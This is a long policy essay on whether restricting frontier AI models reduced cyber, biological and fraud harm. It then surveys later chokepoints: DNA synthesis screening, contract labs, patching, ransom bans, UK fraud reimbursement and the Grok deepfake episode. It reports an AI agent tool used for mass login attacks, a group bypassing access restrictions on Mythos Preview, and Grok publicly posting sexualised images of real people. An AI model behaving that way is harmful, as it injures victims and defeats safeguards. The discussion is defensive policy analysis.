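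Attackers used some of the GitLab flaws. Alpine Linux, which maintains a widely used operating system, rebuilt its GitLab server after an attack through a flaw with the highest severity rating. *Max-Severity GitLab Vulnerability Exploited Against Alpine Linux* (Arghire, 2026) reports that hackers exploited the flaw, while *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes only an attempt. Alpine had upgraded GitLab, but the upgrade alone did not repair the underlying flaw, which was in the programming language Ruby. The attackers therefore took advantage of an incomplete repair and did not need a flaw unknown to defenders.

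Rapid attacks on GitLab also began before GLM-5.3 was available to download. Hackers started exploiting a critical flaw shortly after its disclosure in August, while Z.ai was still withholding the weights (Arghire, *Critical GitLab Flaw Exploited Shortly After Disclosure*, August 20, 2026). In September, they exploited a flaw one day after its disclosure (Arghire, *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure*, 2026). GLM-5.3 did not start these attacks, though it may have made them faster or more common.

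Several companies and their customers suffered harm. Le Fil IA reports that someone published a password-stealing version of LiteLLM, a tool for connecting programs to AI models. Zeabur, a hosting company, decided to close after attackers compromised 321,810 accounts, and eMudhra left the certificate business. Quest Diagnostics, a laboratory company that serves about half of American hospitals and doctors, reported that patient data had been exposed.

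Microsoft reported the clearest sign of AI in an attack. It attributed a break-in at the software company ConnectWise to a group aligned with China. The group used ARTEX, an open tool that lets AI agents test a system's defences, against the Microsoft accounts of more than 2,250 organisations. It made about 2,900 login attempts a minute and sometimes gained high-level access within three hours. The attack relied heavily on rapid login attempts, which do not require a model that is very good at building exploits, so restricting Mythos Preview was unlikely to prevent it.

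### Three readings

Anthropic argued that the restriction worked because trusted defenders found thousands of flaws before attackers had a similar model. The order of events and the surge in recorded flaws in April and May support this. The main doubts are how many of those flaws defenders had repaired by the end of August, and how many they could have found without the model. A small online group also got around the restriction and into Mythos Preview on the day it was announced.

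Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued on 6 October that openness had changed little. He said GLM-5.3 had reached the supposedly dangerous level and its weights had been public for over a month, yet there was little public evidence of new harm. He also wrote that if Mythos had been released as an open-weight model by accident, "the world would have been more or less fine". He thought cybersecurity incidents would have increased, but as an acceleration rather than a sudden change in the level of risk. He added that warnings of crippling attacks on essential systems could now prove false.

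He was criticizing language like that of the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who said in April that Mythos in criminal hands would be "an actual disaster". Anthropic had been more careful, writing in its announcement of Project Glasswing that the consequences of such abilities spreading "could be severe".

Lambert returned to the question after Black October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), published on 30 October. He largely stood by his argument but admitted that he was nervous about it. He conceded that "fine" had been too vague, and that some of the people he criticised had reasonably predicted an unstable period. He now expected an expensive change in how the whole industry makes and maintains software, but still thought people would manage it. He took reports of overstretched emergency teams as a sign that the system was working.

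He also used Epoch AI's Firefox trial to explain why a flaw does not lead directly to harm. An attacker with that exploit must still set up a malicious website and get people to visit it. He is right about the extra steps, but they would slow an attacker much less than building the exploit used to. Setting up a website is cheap, and the phishing trials showed that getting people to click is not especially hard.

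Lambert originally argued that an open-weight Mythos would have done little harm in April, because September was quiet after GLM-5.3's release. The larger problem with this argument is that by September, defenders had been searching for flaws for almost five months with Mythos Preview and other new models. An attacker in April would have faced the software as it was before that work. If the head start worked, we would expect a quiet September, so the lack of attacks can't show that the head start was unnecessary.

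On the third reading, the danger is real but slower than the April warnings suggested. Joshua Saxe, who favours wide access to hosted models, considers open-weight ones a serious threat. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, he argues that no single task holds back most cybercrime. Criminal groups already have people who sell access to victims, move money and trade in tools. An AI agent that helps with many tasks and runs on their own computers could transform their business. If he is right, we should look for a gradual increase in the number of attacks each group can carry out as it learns to use the new tools, rather than for one spectacular failure of the internet.

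A Lawfare commentary accepts that the danger is real but calls trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". It recommends that governments prepare for a world where everyone can run a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. The events of 2026 support the prediction that such models spread, but the months of delay may still have been worthwhile, because governments and companies could have used them to prepare.

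The third reading fits the evidence best. It is hard to believe that GLM-5.3 gives attackers no help, given Epoch AI's trial, or that a model of this kind quickly brings down essential services, given what happened in the weeks after its release. But the third reading is also the easiest to defend, because almost any increase in attacks would be consistent with it. Someone who holds it should say how large an increase they expect and by when.

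### What would have happened otherwise

Measuring what the restriction achieved would require comparing these months with the same months in a world where everyone got Mythos Preview in April. The closest available comparison is the public release of GPT-5.5. No disaster followed it, but GPT-5.5 was weaker at developing exploits, and OpenAI could monitor its users and refuse their requests. We can therefore learn something from that release about offering a capable hosted model with safeguards, but little about giving everyone Mythos Preview without them.

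The effect of publishing GLM-5.3 is almost as hard to isolate. Attackers could already download GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, and in the week of Z.ai's announcement, the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Within about ten weeks of GLM-5.3's release, Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AISI later found comparable to Mythos 5. GLM-5.3 was clearly the best open-weight model for attackers for only about two months.

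Victims can rarely tell whether an attacker used a model, or which one, and no provider has records of how a model is used on a criminal's own server. Lambert's observation that nobody had publicly blamed GLM-5.3 for a serious attack is therefore weaker evidence than it would be for a hosted model.

A month or two is also too short to detect anything but a very large effect. Suppose, as an invented example, that 50 serious attacks normally happen each month and a new open-weight model adds ten. Monthly counts typically vary by about seven up or down by chance, so one month with 60 attacks would be weak evidence. After six months, the total would be about 360 instead of 300, a difference that chance would rarely produce. But by then attackers would have newer models and defenders would have repaired more software, so it would be hard to tell what caused the increase.

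Comparing programs would be more informative than comparing months. Researchers could match software that Project Glasswing's members had checked with similar software they had not, and see which was attacked more after August. The matching would be difficult because members chose the most important software, which attackers also prefer. It would be easier to give GLM-5.3 the April and September versions of both kinds of program and count how many of each it could break into. If its success rate fell further for the software that members had checked, the head start would be part of the reason.

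## Chokepoints after the model: biological weapons

A biological attack needs materials, equipment and laboratory work that a model cannot supply. Suppliers sell many of these and may refuse customers who seem suspicious. Their checks work regardless of which model a customer used, so they remain useful after open-weight models gain abilities that were restricted in other models.

A good chokepoint has to meet much the same conditions as a restriction on a model: the attack must depend on that step, few suppliers provide it, those suppliers can recognise attackers, and substitutes are scarce.

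### What a DNA supplier can see

Laboratories routinely order custom-made DNA online. The customer sends a genetic sequence as a computer file, and the supplier makes the DNA and ships it. Scientists use this synthetic DNA to develop vaccines, diagnostic tests and new crops. In 2002, microbiologists spent $300,000 building one virus's genome from scratch. The materials would now cost less than $1,000, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a guide for policymakers from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank.

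The guide compares more than 200 points at which someone could intervene in a biological attack, including the sale of pipettes and safety cabinets. It rates synthetic DNA the most promising, because almost every way of engineering a pathogen that could cause a pandemic requires it. Only about 200 companies worldwide make gene-length DNA, with a third of them in China, a quarter in the United States and 11% in the European Union.

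A supplier can also learn more about a customer's intentions from a DNA order than from most laboratory purchases. It can compare the sequence with those of known dangerous pathogens and toxins, and check who is asking for it. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* finds that recent guidelines agree that suppliers should verify every customer's identity and, if an order contains a "sequence of concern", also establish that the customer is a legitimate user with a legitimate use for it.

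A company that hosts a model has a harder task than a supplier of synthetic DNA, because almost anyone might ask a question about virology, while few people have a reason to order part of a dangerous pathogen's genome. Those few include vaccine researchers, so the supplier still has to judge the customer. Berman (2026), in *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, warns that a malicious person may work at a respectable institution or pose as a qualified researcher.

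Checking customers used to be expensive because employees had to look up publications, employers and sanctions lists. IFP cites a study in which AI assistance cut the cost from $14.04 to $1.18 per customer, with accuracy at least as good as a human reviewer's. A supplier with 10,000 new customers a year would save about $129,000.

### How many suppliers have to screen

Companies that screen voluntarily have formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, estimates that members hold 80% of the world market, so about one order in five probably goes unscreened. The 80% figure makes coverage look better than it is. Berman gives the consortium 36 members, fewer than a fifth of the roughly 200 suppliers that IFP counts. Some other companies also screen, but researchers know less about them. Of the 56 suppliers and other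 interested organisations invited to take part in *Screening State of Play*, a 2024 survey, only 18 did, and 14 of those were consortium members.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that suppliers who screen stop 90% of dangerous orders, and that an attacker chooses suppliers at random.

| Suppliers that screen | Chance that one dangerous order gets through | Chance that at least one of five gets through |
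|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82% | Almost 100% |
| 60% | 46% | 95% |
| 80% | 28% | 81% |
| 100% | 10% | 41% |

The last column assumes that a refusal has no consequences. If suppliers reported every dangerous order they stopped, and the police then ended the attempt, the attacker's chance of success with 80% coverage would be 28% rather than 81%. That is lower than the 41% for universal screening without reports. The response to a refusal can therefore matter as much as the number of suppliers that screen.

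In IFP's more detailed model, which also includes deterrence, screening achieves almost nothing while only a few suppliers do it, but rapidly becomes more effective once coverage passes 50 to 60%. IFP's target for 2030 is for more than 80% of companies to screen and for 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

IFP argues that partial coverage works best when attackers can't tell which suppliers screen. It compares screening to LoJack, a hidden transmitter that helped American police find stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that adopted it, although fewer than 2% of cars had one. The comparison is helpful but too optimistic, because a professional thief steals many cars and will eventually take one with a transmitter, while someone planning a biological attack may need to succeed only once. IFP's own model, in which low coverage achieves almost nothing,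 is the better guide.

### Tests of screening and repairs

Outsiders have tested these checks for 20 years, and the checks have often failed. Berman recounts that a journalist in 2006 and MIT researchers in 2024 were able to order DNA that should have raised concern. A larger study in 2025 suggested that many suppliers shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate screening. Other experts disputed its methods, but IFP says several unpublished studies, done with industry and government, support the general conclusion.

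The best-documented fix to suppliers' screening software followed a test by Microsoft researchers, who reported in *Science* in 2025 that the programs missed many potentially harmful sequences designed with AI. The researchers had told the software's makers before publishing, and the updated versions caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work.

Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) warn in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that advances in AI and biotechnology may have left many current checks inadequate without further updates. The three work for Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds biosecurity projects and produced the IFP guide. They have championed screening and remain optimistic about it, but say they would give it lower priority if it became much less reliable.

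### Which rules are binding

As of late 2026, no country with a large share of synthetic DNA suppliers required all of them to screen orders. According to IFP, many don't screen voluntarily because they think the risk is small, since there is no known case of anyone using synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon. Screening also costs them money, while its benefits go to everyone.

| | Position in late 2026 | Proposed change |
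|---|---|---|
| United States | Binding on recipients of federal research money, in stages until October 2027 | A law covering all suppliers |
| United Kingdom | Government guidance | Mandatory screening, a stated priority since 2025 |
| European Union | No EU-wide legal duty | Mandatory screening under the Biotech Act |

The American policy dates from 5 November 2026. It replaced a 2024 framework that federal agencies had been ordered in May 2025 to revise or replace, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the new rules. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must use approved screening software, verify its customers, report suspicious orders and keep records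 for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set the standards and test both the software and the suppliers, which previously attested to their own compliance.

A researcher who breaks the rules can immediately lose their funding and be barred from federal money for up to five years. The violation can also count against their whole institution, so universities have a strong reason to control what their laboratories buy.

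But the policy does not bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, so a supplier that sells only to them has little reason to pay for screening. A future president could also revise the policy, and NIST's duties depend on funding. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST's money was secure, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of coverage in *Science*.

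A law could close these gaps, and bipartisan bills are before both chambers of Congress. One, from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, would cover every supplier that sells to American customers and require audits and realistic tests, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA companies signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) presents the letter as a sign of broad support. Both groups also have commercial reasons to sign. Suppliers that already screen would no longer have to compete with cheaper rivals that don't, and AI companies might face less pressure to restrict their models if all DNA suppliers had to screen orders.

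The European Commission proposed the Biotech Act in December 2025. It would introduce common screening and reporting duties, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*, and PharmaSource's *The European Biotech Act Explained* forecast its adoption in late 2026 or 2027. Health ministers reached an agreement in June 2026, but Euronews' *EU ministers reach consensus on Biotech Act directive* (2026) describes it as covering modified micro-organisms and the processing of organs, not screening.

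RAND Europe's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) compares three policies over ten years. It estimates average net benefits of €193 million a year from voluntary guidance, €1.1 billion from a condition on research funding, and €4.6 billion from a law that covers everyone. The funding condition, which resembles the new American policy, yields about a quarter of the law's net benefit. The estimates account for some attackers who keep trying or turn to suppliers outside Europe.

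The ranking of the three policies is more reliable than the monetary estimates, which depend on how often rare disasters would happen and how well screening would stop them. Sentinel Bio also helped fund RAND's research. IFP cites a similar analysis for Britain, which put the benefit of mandatory screening at £3.50 for every £1 spent.

Even if America and Europe both passed screening laws, buyers could still turn to suppliers elsewhere. India has 31 companies that make custom genetic material, the third-highest number in the world, according to *India's DNA synthesis landscape*. Indian law controls some exports but does not require suppliers to screen domestic orders. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins 2026) suggests that American rules could spread through trade, because foreign suppliers want American customers. IFP knows of at least one case, in which a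 German supplier adopted better screening software because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants.

### Machines that make DNA in the laboratory

A benchtop synthesiser makes DNA in the user's own laboratory. A laboratory that owns one can make some of its DNA without placing an order, so no supplier checks those sequences. The manufacturer can check the buyer when it sells the machine, but the buyer's staff and plans may change later.

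Manufacturers can restore some control by connecting the machine to outside screening software. The American policy requires new machines to reject any job that approved software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Requiring authorisation makes a machine more like a hosted model than an open-weight one, because someone outside the laboratory can still refuse a request.

The rule does not cover the many machines already in laboratories. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, whom 王 quotes, considers this a continuing risk. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back old machines or offer trade-ins, but does not require them to. The proposed European law would also cover benchtop machines. In June and November 2026, Sentinel Bio's staff reported that they knew of nobody working full-time on securing these machines.

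For now, benchtop machines weaken the chokepoint but don't remove it. Long, accurate DNA is still hard to make outside commercial suppliers, so relatively few companies sell it. If the machines get better and cheaper before manufacturers build in controls, thousands of laboratories will be able to make dangerous DNA, up from a few hundred companies. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* argues that checks on commercial suppliers would still be useful, but that others would have to share responsibility for screening.

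### Skill that is hard to write down

Turning DNA into a weapon takes laboratory skill. Historians of biological weapons distinguish explicit knowledge, which people can write down, from tacit knowledge, which they acquire through practice and by working with experienced colleagues. A model can supply a great deal of explicit knowledge but less tacit knowledge.

The best-known example is the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which in the early 1990s had money, trained scientists and its own laboratories. It tried several times to spread biological agents, but none of these attempts is known to have killed anyone. The cult later killed more than a dozen people with a chemical weapon on the Tokyo subway. For *Aum Shinrikyo*, Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2011) interviewed former members and concluded that the biological programme had failed partly because its staff lacked tacit knowledge. They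 nonetheless compared tolerating such groups to playing Russian roulette, since a group that fails repeatedly may eventually succeed.

State programmes also struggled, despite far greater resources. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that their results depended on stable teams, good management and the free exchange of experience. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people, yet moving work between its sites was slow and difficult. Secrecy made matters worse by keeping people from learning from each other. A terrorist group has to be at least as secretive and can recruit from far fewer people.

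Other researchers think this history is a poor guide to the future. Brent and McKelvey argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025) that AI companies' safety assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier. In their view, people can put much of this knowledge into words, and a model can then pass it on. A model can also answer questions as they arise, which a textbook can't. IFP likewise expects AI to let many more people carry out sophisticated laboratory work.

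The trial of 153 novices supports the historians' view, since participants with access to models were no more likely to finish the core tasks than those without. But it tested models from 2025 on people working alone, and many of Aum's problems were organisational. Good advice from a model may not solve the problems of a group whose members fear reporting failure to their leader. However, a model might let one trained person do work that once needed several specialists, and so avoid some of those problems. The historical cases are also few, and all predate cheap synthetic DNA.

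Many biological attacks would fail for lack of skill, but skill is a poor chokepoint because nobody can watch a person practise in a private laboratory or make them forget what they have learned. Governments can control it only when an attacker has to buy it from somebody else.

### Laboratories for hire

Drug companies and universities often pay contract research organisations to do experiments for them. In some newer laboratories, robots carry out instructions sent by clients elsewhere. These services let a small company test an idea without building a laboratory. They might also let a person with no practical skill get experiments done.

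Automation could make hands-on skill less of a barrier even if AI models never become good at teaching it. Someone would still need the expertise to design experiments and understand why they fail, but models may be better at that work than at teaching someone to use a pipette. In the 2025 trials, models helped novices far more with biology problems on a computer than with laboratory tasks.

However, staff at a laboratory for hire can ask who the client is and what the work is for, and they can refuse it. Laboratories could adopt the checks that DNA suppliers use, verifying every client's identity and asking for evidence of a legitimate purpose when the work is sensitive. Judging an experiment is harder than comparing a DNA sequence with a list, and a laboratory under a confidentiality agreement may know little about its client's wider plans. The American policy of November 2026 covers purchases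 of DNA and benchtop machines but does not impose the same customer checks on laboratories for hire.

Sentinel Bio has started a programme to secure contract laboratories, automated laboratories and some physical materials. Monrad and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to design effective safeguards across the biological supply chain without obstructing honest users. They also want better ways to pass warnings to the police. If a laboratory refuses a client without telling anyone, the client may go to a competitor.

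| Step | Does the attack need it? | Suppliers | Can they recognise attackers? | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering synthetic DNA | Almost always, for an engineered pandemic | About 200 | Often, from the order and the customer | Suppliers that don't screen, and some routes that need no synthetic DNA |
| Benchtop machines | No | Few makers, many owners | At the sale, and later if the machine is connected to screening software | Commercial orders |
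| Hands-on skill | Yes | None who can withdraw it | No | Recruits, hired laboratories and perhaps AI guidance |
| Laboratories for hire | No, for a skilled group | Many | Sometimes, if staff know the purpose | A private laboratory |

By these tests, DNA orders are the best of the four chokepoints and probably a better one than general-purpose AI models. A DNA supplier sees a more revealing request than an AI company does, and nobody can download its product. The DNA chokepoint matters even more for specialist biological models, which may be too cheap to restrict for long, because their designs are only computer files until someone makes the DNA.

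Checks on hired laboratories would add less protection today, because many attackers with the skill to plan a project could do the work themselves. The checks will become more valuable if AI lets unskilled people plan projects that only a professional laboratory can carry out. Building a system of checks takes years, so governments have good reason to start before that happens.

### Limiting the harm after a release

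If an attacker gets past every check, doctors and public health authorities can still limit the damage without knowing who the attacker was or which model, if any, gave advice. In the earlier formula, their work reduces K, the harm at stake whether or not the attacker has the model.

Early detection is especially valuable against a contagious disease. If infections double every four days, an outbreak that has infected 800 people had infected only 100 people 12 days earlier. Health authorities can detect outbreaks sooner by having hospitals report unusual illnesses quickly and by testing sewage for signs of disease, but this helps only if someone acts on the warning. If a disease does not spread between people, early detection still lets doctors treat those who were exposed before they become seriously ill.

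Investigators can also try to trace the source. The eight years of records that the American policy requires could help them connect a pathogen to an order, even one that looked harmless at the time. The prospect of being caught may deter a government or a careful criminal, though it would have less effect on someone who expects to die in the attack. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard plan for American biosecurity, has separate chapters on detection, attribution and response. A country that can contain an outbreak quickly also gives attackers less reason to start one.

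Vaccines and treatments could eventually do more than any of these checks, but they have to reach billions of people. IFP notes that although the Covid-19 vaccination campaign was the fastest in history, poor countries waited more than two years for adequate coverage. It expects that if an attack came soon, most people would again have to stay at home and wait. IFP therefore sees DNA screening as a way to gain time for stronger defences, much as Toner sees restrictions on models.

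Gronvall agrees that screening DNA orders is necessary but calls it only one tool among many. She wants governments to spend more on developing vaccines and preparing hospitals. Those investments would also save lives in a natural pandemic, which screening could not prevent.

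## Chokepoints after the model: hacking, fraud and abusive images

Hackers, fraudsters and people who make abusive images need things that other people control, though they need no laboratory and buy nothing as revealing as a pathogen's DNA. A hacker has to get into someone else's computer, a fraudster needs an account to receive the money, and someone who wants to humiliate a victim in public needs a website to show the pictures. The people who run those computers, accounts and websites can refuse access, whichever model the attacker used.

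### Hacking: from a flaw to a profit

A gang that has found a flaw in a hospital's software must still find a copy of the software it can reach, usually over the internet, and use the flaw to get in. The first computer it enters rarely holds the patient records, so it has to move through the network and gain wider permissions. Then it has to make money from that access by demanding a ransom or selling what it stole.

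Defenders can act at each of these four steps, and the effects of modest defences compound. If the gang has an 80% chance of success at each step, it completes all four 41% of the time. Defences that cut each chance to 60% would bring that down to 13%. A model that helps the gang at every step raises its overall chance of success in the same way.

Patching, or installing the repair for a flaw, permanently stops attackers from using that flaw if it is done before they attack. It often comes too late, because organisations tend to take weeks to repair flaws that attackers may exploit within a day. Silcock reports that two security teams found the PHP flaws of Black October with the help of hosted models from OpenAI and Google, and that PHP's developers planned to publish the details together with the fix. But the news leaked, another company released its own fixes six hours early, and attackers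 were using the flaws before the official repair came out.

An audit had found one of those flaws in 2024. The developers left it unfixed because they had more pressing problems, could not agree on a fix, and saw no way for anyone to exploit it. Models are now good at turning a theoretical weakness into a working attack, so flaws once judged harmless need checking again.

Many website owners shut down their servers until they could install the PHP fix. This is a crude defence, but an attacker can't exploit a server that is switched off. Disconnecting a hospital machine that never needed an internet connection causes little disruption and also protects it from flaws that nobody has found yet.

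Attackers who steal or guess a password may not need a software flaw. Multi-factor login asks for something besides the password, such as a code sent to a phone or a physical key. Microsoft researchers estimated in 2023 that it cut the risk of losing control of an account by about 99%. At the speed of the October attack on Microsoft accounts, a group can make over 500,000 guesses in three hours, but a correct guess is not enough to get into an account that also requires a physical key. Codes are weaker because a fraudster can persuade someone to read one out. Multi-factor login doesn't help against a flaw like the one in PHP, which let attackers run code without logging in.

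Detection means watching a network for signs of an intruder, such as an account that suddenly copies thousands of files. It can work even if nobody knew about the flaw or the stolen password, but it has to be fast. Some intruders now need only a few hours, so a security team that reads its alerts only once a day could miss the whole break-in. Software that automatically isolates a suspicious computer can respond in time, though in a hospital it may also cut off a machine that a doctor is using. It is hard to say how well detection works against AI agents, because AISI's simulated networks, the best-known test of whole attacks, have no active defenders.

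The last step is getting paid. In July 2025 the British government said it would ban public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure from paying ransoms. The argument for a ban is that paying may make sense for the victim but finances attacks on everyone else. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that victims paid about $814 million in 2024, roughly a third less than the year before. That fall is weak evidence for bans, because police operations and better backups may explain much of it.

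AI could also undo some of the effect of a ban on ransom payments. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack costs a gang $20,000 and one victim in four pays $200,000. The gang takes in $50,000 per attack on average, a profit of $30,000. If a ban cuts the share who pay to one in twenty, average income falls to $10,000 and the gang loses money. But if an AI agent then cuts the cost of an attack to $1,000, the gang makes $9,000 per attack. As attacks get cheaper, a ban has to stop more of the payments to make them unprofitable. A ban also does nothing about spies, who don't want a ransom, and a hospital that can't pay could be left without its records while patients wait.

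### The banks behind email spam

The best historical evidence that payments can be a chokepoint comes from spam. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced everything a spammer needs to turn an email into money. They bought medicines, replica goods and software advertised in spam and recorded which companies took part in each sale.

Savage (2013), one of the researchers, explains that they were looking for the resource that spammers would find hardest to replace and whose loss would hurt profits most. They found that it was the bank that accepted card payments for the seller. Schwartz (2011), in *3 Banks Service Majority Of Spam-Driven Sales*, reports that a handful of banks handled payments for 95% of the products, and three handled most of them. One bank in Azerbaijan processed more than 60% of the researchers' own purchases, according to the project's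 page at ICIR, a research centre in Berkeley.

A spammer can replace a blocked web address in minutes, but replacing a bank means persuading another one to accept a risky customer. The sellers' profits were also small, at 16.3% of revenue by Savage's figures, so a rise in costs of about a fifth would have eliminated them.

Several of the same researchers published a follow-up in 2012, after companies whose products the spammers copied had begun complaining to the card networks. Banks closed sellers' accounts in response, and some sellers struggled to replace them. The companies had to keep complaining, because sellers who found another bank could start again.

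Cryptocurrency has since weakened this control, but unevenly. A seller of cheap pills who stops taking cards loses customers, because they can shop elsewhere. A hospital whose records are locked doesn't have that choice, and will buy cryptocurrency if the gang demands it. Keen customers may also be willing to use it. CivitAI, a site that distributes image-generating models, turned to cryptocurrency when mainstream payment companies withdrew (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026, *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*). But most people still buy cryptocurrency with ordinary money, so a bank or an exchange may be able to stop the payment before the money leaves the banking system.

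### Fraud: making banks share the loss

Email filters stop many scams before anyone reads them, and some researchers think the main limit on spear phishing is such safeguards rather than the work of writing emails. But scammers can approach victims by phone, on social media or through a dating app instead. If a scammer persuades the victim, the next chance to stop the fraud is when the victim sends the money.

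Authorised push payment fraud, in which a scammer tricks the victim into making the transfer, cost consumers in Britain £460 million in 2023. The victim's bank can check whether the name on the receiving account matches the one the victim typed, delay an unusual payment, or phone the victim to talk them out of it, which bank staff call "breaking the spell". Scammers prepare their victims for these checks, for example by giving them an excuse for why the name won't match.

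Banks often get several chances to stop a romance scam. The trade body UK Finance says that victims make 9.7 payments on average before they realise what is happening. If a bank had an independent 10% chance of convincing the victim at each payment that it was a scam, it would succeed in nearly two thirds of cases with that many payments, although often after the victim had already lost a lot of money.

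Since October 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had to reimburse most scam victims, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. Before then, receiving firms had little financial reason to look for mule accounts, which criminals use to collect and move stolen money. According to Payment Systems Regulator data updated in July (PSR, 2026), victims got back £316 million in the first 18 months, or 88% of the losses that qualified. Firms refused only 3% of claims because the customer had been careless.

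Fraud also fell, though refunding victims does not necessarily reduce it. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, found that the value of these scams in the policy's first year was about 21% below its 2023 level, a fall worth £73 million a year. At the five firms that had received the most fraud relative to their size, the rate of incoming fraud fell by between 52% and 94%. At the five that had received the least, it fell by no more than 23%. We would expect this pattern if liability caused the fall, since the worst firms had the most to lose. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Firms with unusually bad figures tend to improve anyway, but the worst firms had rates 25 to 40 times those of the best.

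Other measures may also have helped. A Frontier Economics presentation places name checks and a law on delaying payments outside the evaluation, so we can't tell how much each measure contributed. UK Finance also objects that the evaluation undercounts romance and investment scams, which victims can take months or years to report. Frontier Economics compared only scams reported within six months, both before and after the change, so the comparison is fair for scams reported quickly but doesn't measure the effect on those reported later.

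Some criminals probably switched to payments that the policy doesn't cover. Losses from scams involving international transfers rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the policy caused all of that increase, the net fall in fraud was about £34 million a year, less than the £44–56 million a year that firms spent on prevention and administration. That assumption is pessimistic, and fraud might have grown without the policy, partly because of AI. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges also rose, from about £59 million to £153 million, but that growth began well before the policy.

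The British policy therefore seems to have reduced fraud, though by less than the headline figure suggests. Because banks must pay for fraud, they have a reason to stop it no matter how the scammer wrote the messages, which is an advantage over restricting AI models. There was also little sign that customers became careless once they could expect a refund. In a January 2025 survey, only 24% of consumers knew about the policy.

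### Grok: when one company controls the tool and the audience

A sexual deepfake is a realistic fake sexual image of a real person. According to *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026), making and spreading one used to take four steps. The abuser had to find a suitable tool, get a photo of the victim, generate the image in private and then publish it elsewhere. In December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI made this possible in one step on the social network X. A user could reply to someone's photo and ask xAI's chatbot, Grok, to alter it, and Grok would post the result in the same public conversation.

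In early January, a researcher counted about 6,700 Grok images an hour that were sexually suggestive or showed people with their clothing digitally removed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). The New York Times (2026) estimated that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women within days. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated about three million such images of men, women and children. The group did not look at users' requests, so its total may include pictures of people who don't exist, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

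On 9 January, xAI limited Grok's editing of existing images to paying users. Payment details would in theory make abusers easier to identify, but the deepfake expert Henry Ajder told Fortune (2026) that abusers could easily give false information or use temporary payment methods. Five days later, X restricted Grok's ability to undress real people in images.

The restrictions appear to have made a large difference on X. In a sample from late December and 1 January, about half of Grok's images showed people in minimal clothing. By 13–14 January the share was below 10%, according to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026). Much of that fall must have come before the second restriction took full effect. The measure is also imprecise, because it includes harmless beach photos and misses abusive images of people wearing more.

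The abuse continued after the restrictions. Fontana and colleagues examined about 50,000 public conversations from 19 February to 27 March in which Grok had produced an image. In about 3% of them, a user had asked for a sexualised image of a real person and received one. Four in five of the people shown appeared to be women. The researchers have no comparable figure from before the restrictions, so they cannot tell how much abuse the restrictions prevented.

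xAI also left an easy substitute in place. The restrictions did not cover Grok's own app and website, according to The New York Times' *Musk’s AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days*, and AI Forensics found that users could get far more explicit images there. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* described tests in which ChatGPT, Meta AI and Claude refused prompts that had worked on Grok.

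In *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026) found 156 files on 4chan for adapting image models to depict particular female celebrities, and links on Reddit to 54 commercial "nudify" apps, which produce fake nudes from ordinary photos. A determined abuser could therefore do without Grok. But according to the Times, Grok had within days produced more sexualised images than there were in the collections on other deepfake websites. Many of its users had probably not used those other tools before, and probably not all of them would start when Grok refused.

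The effect of added inconvenience depends on how much of the abuse comes from casual users. Fontana and colleagues traced the confirmed cases to 839 users, of whom 170 repeat users accounted for 56% of the cases. Suppose Grok had refused all 839 users, and 10% of the one-time users and 90% of the repeat users had found another tool (both rates are invented). The refusals would have stopped 74% of the users but only about 45% of the images. That would still have prevented a lot of abuse, and victims who are private individuals might benefit most if casual users mainly target people they know.

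X could also have acted against the most active abusers. Nine accounts were responsible for a fifth of the cases, and the requests were public. Closing those accounts would not have harmed honest users, although some of the abusers would have opened new ones.

### App stores, service providers and platforms

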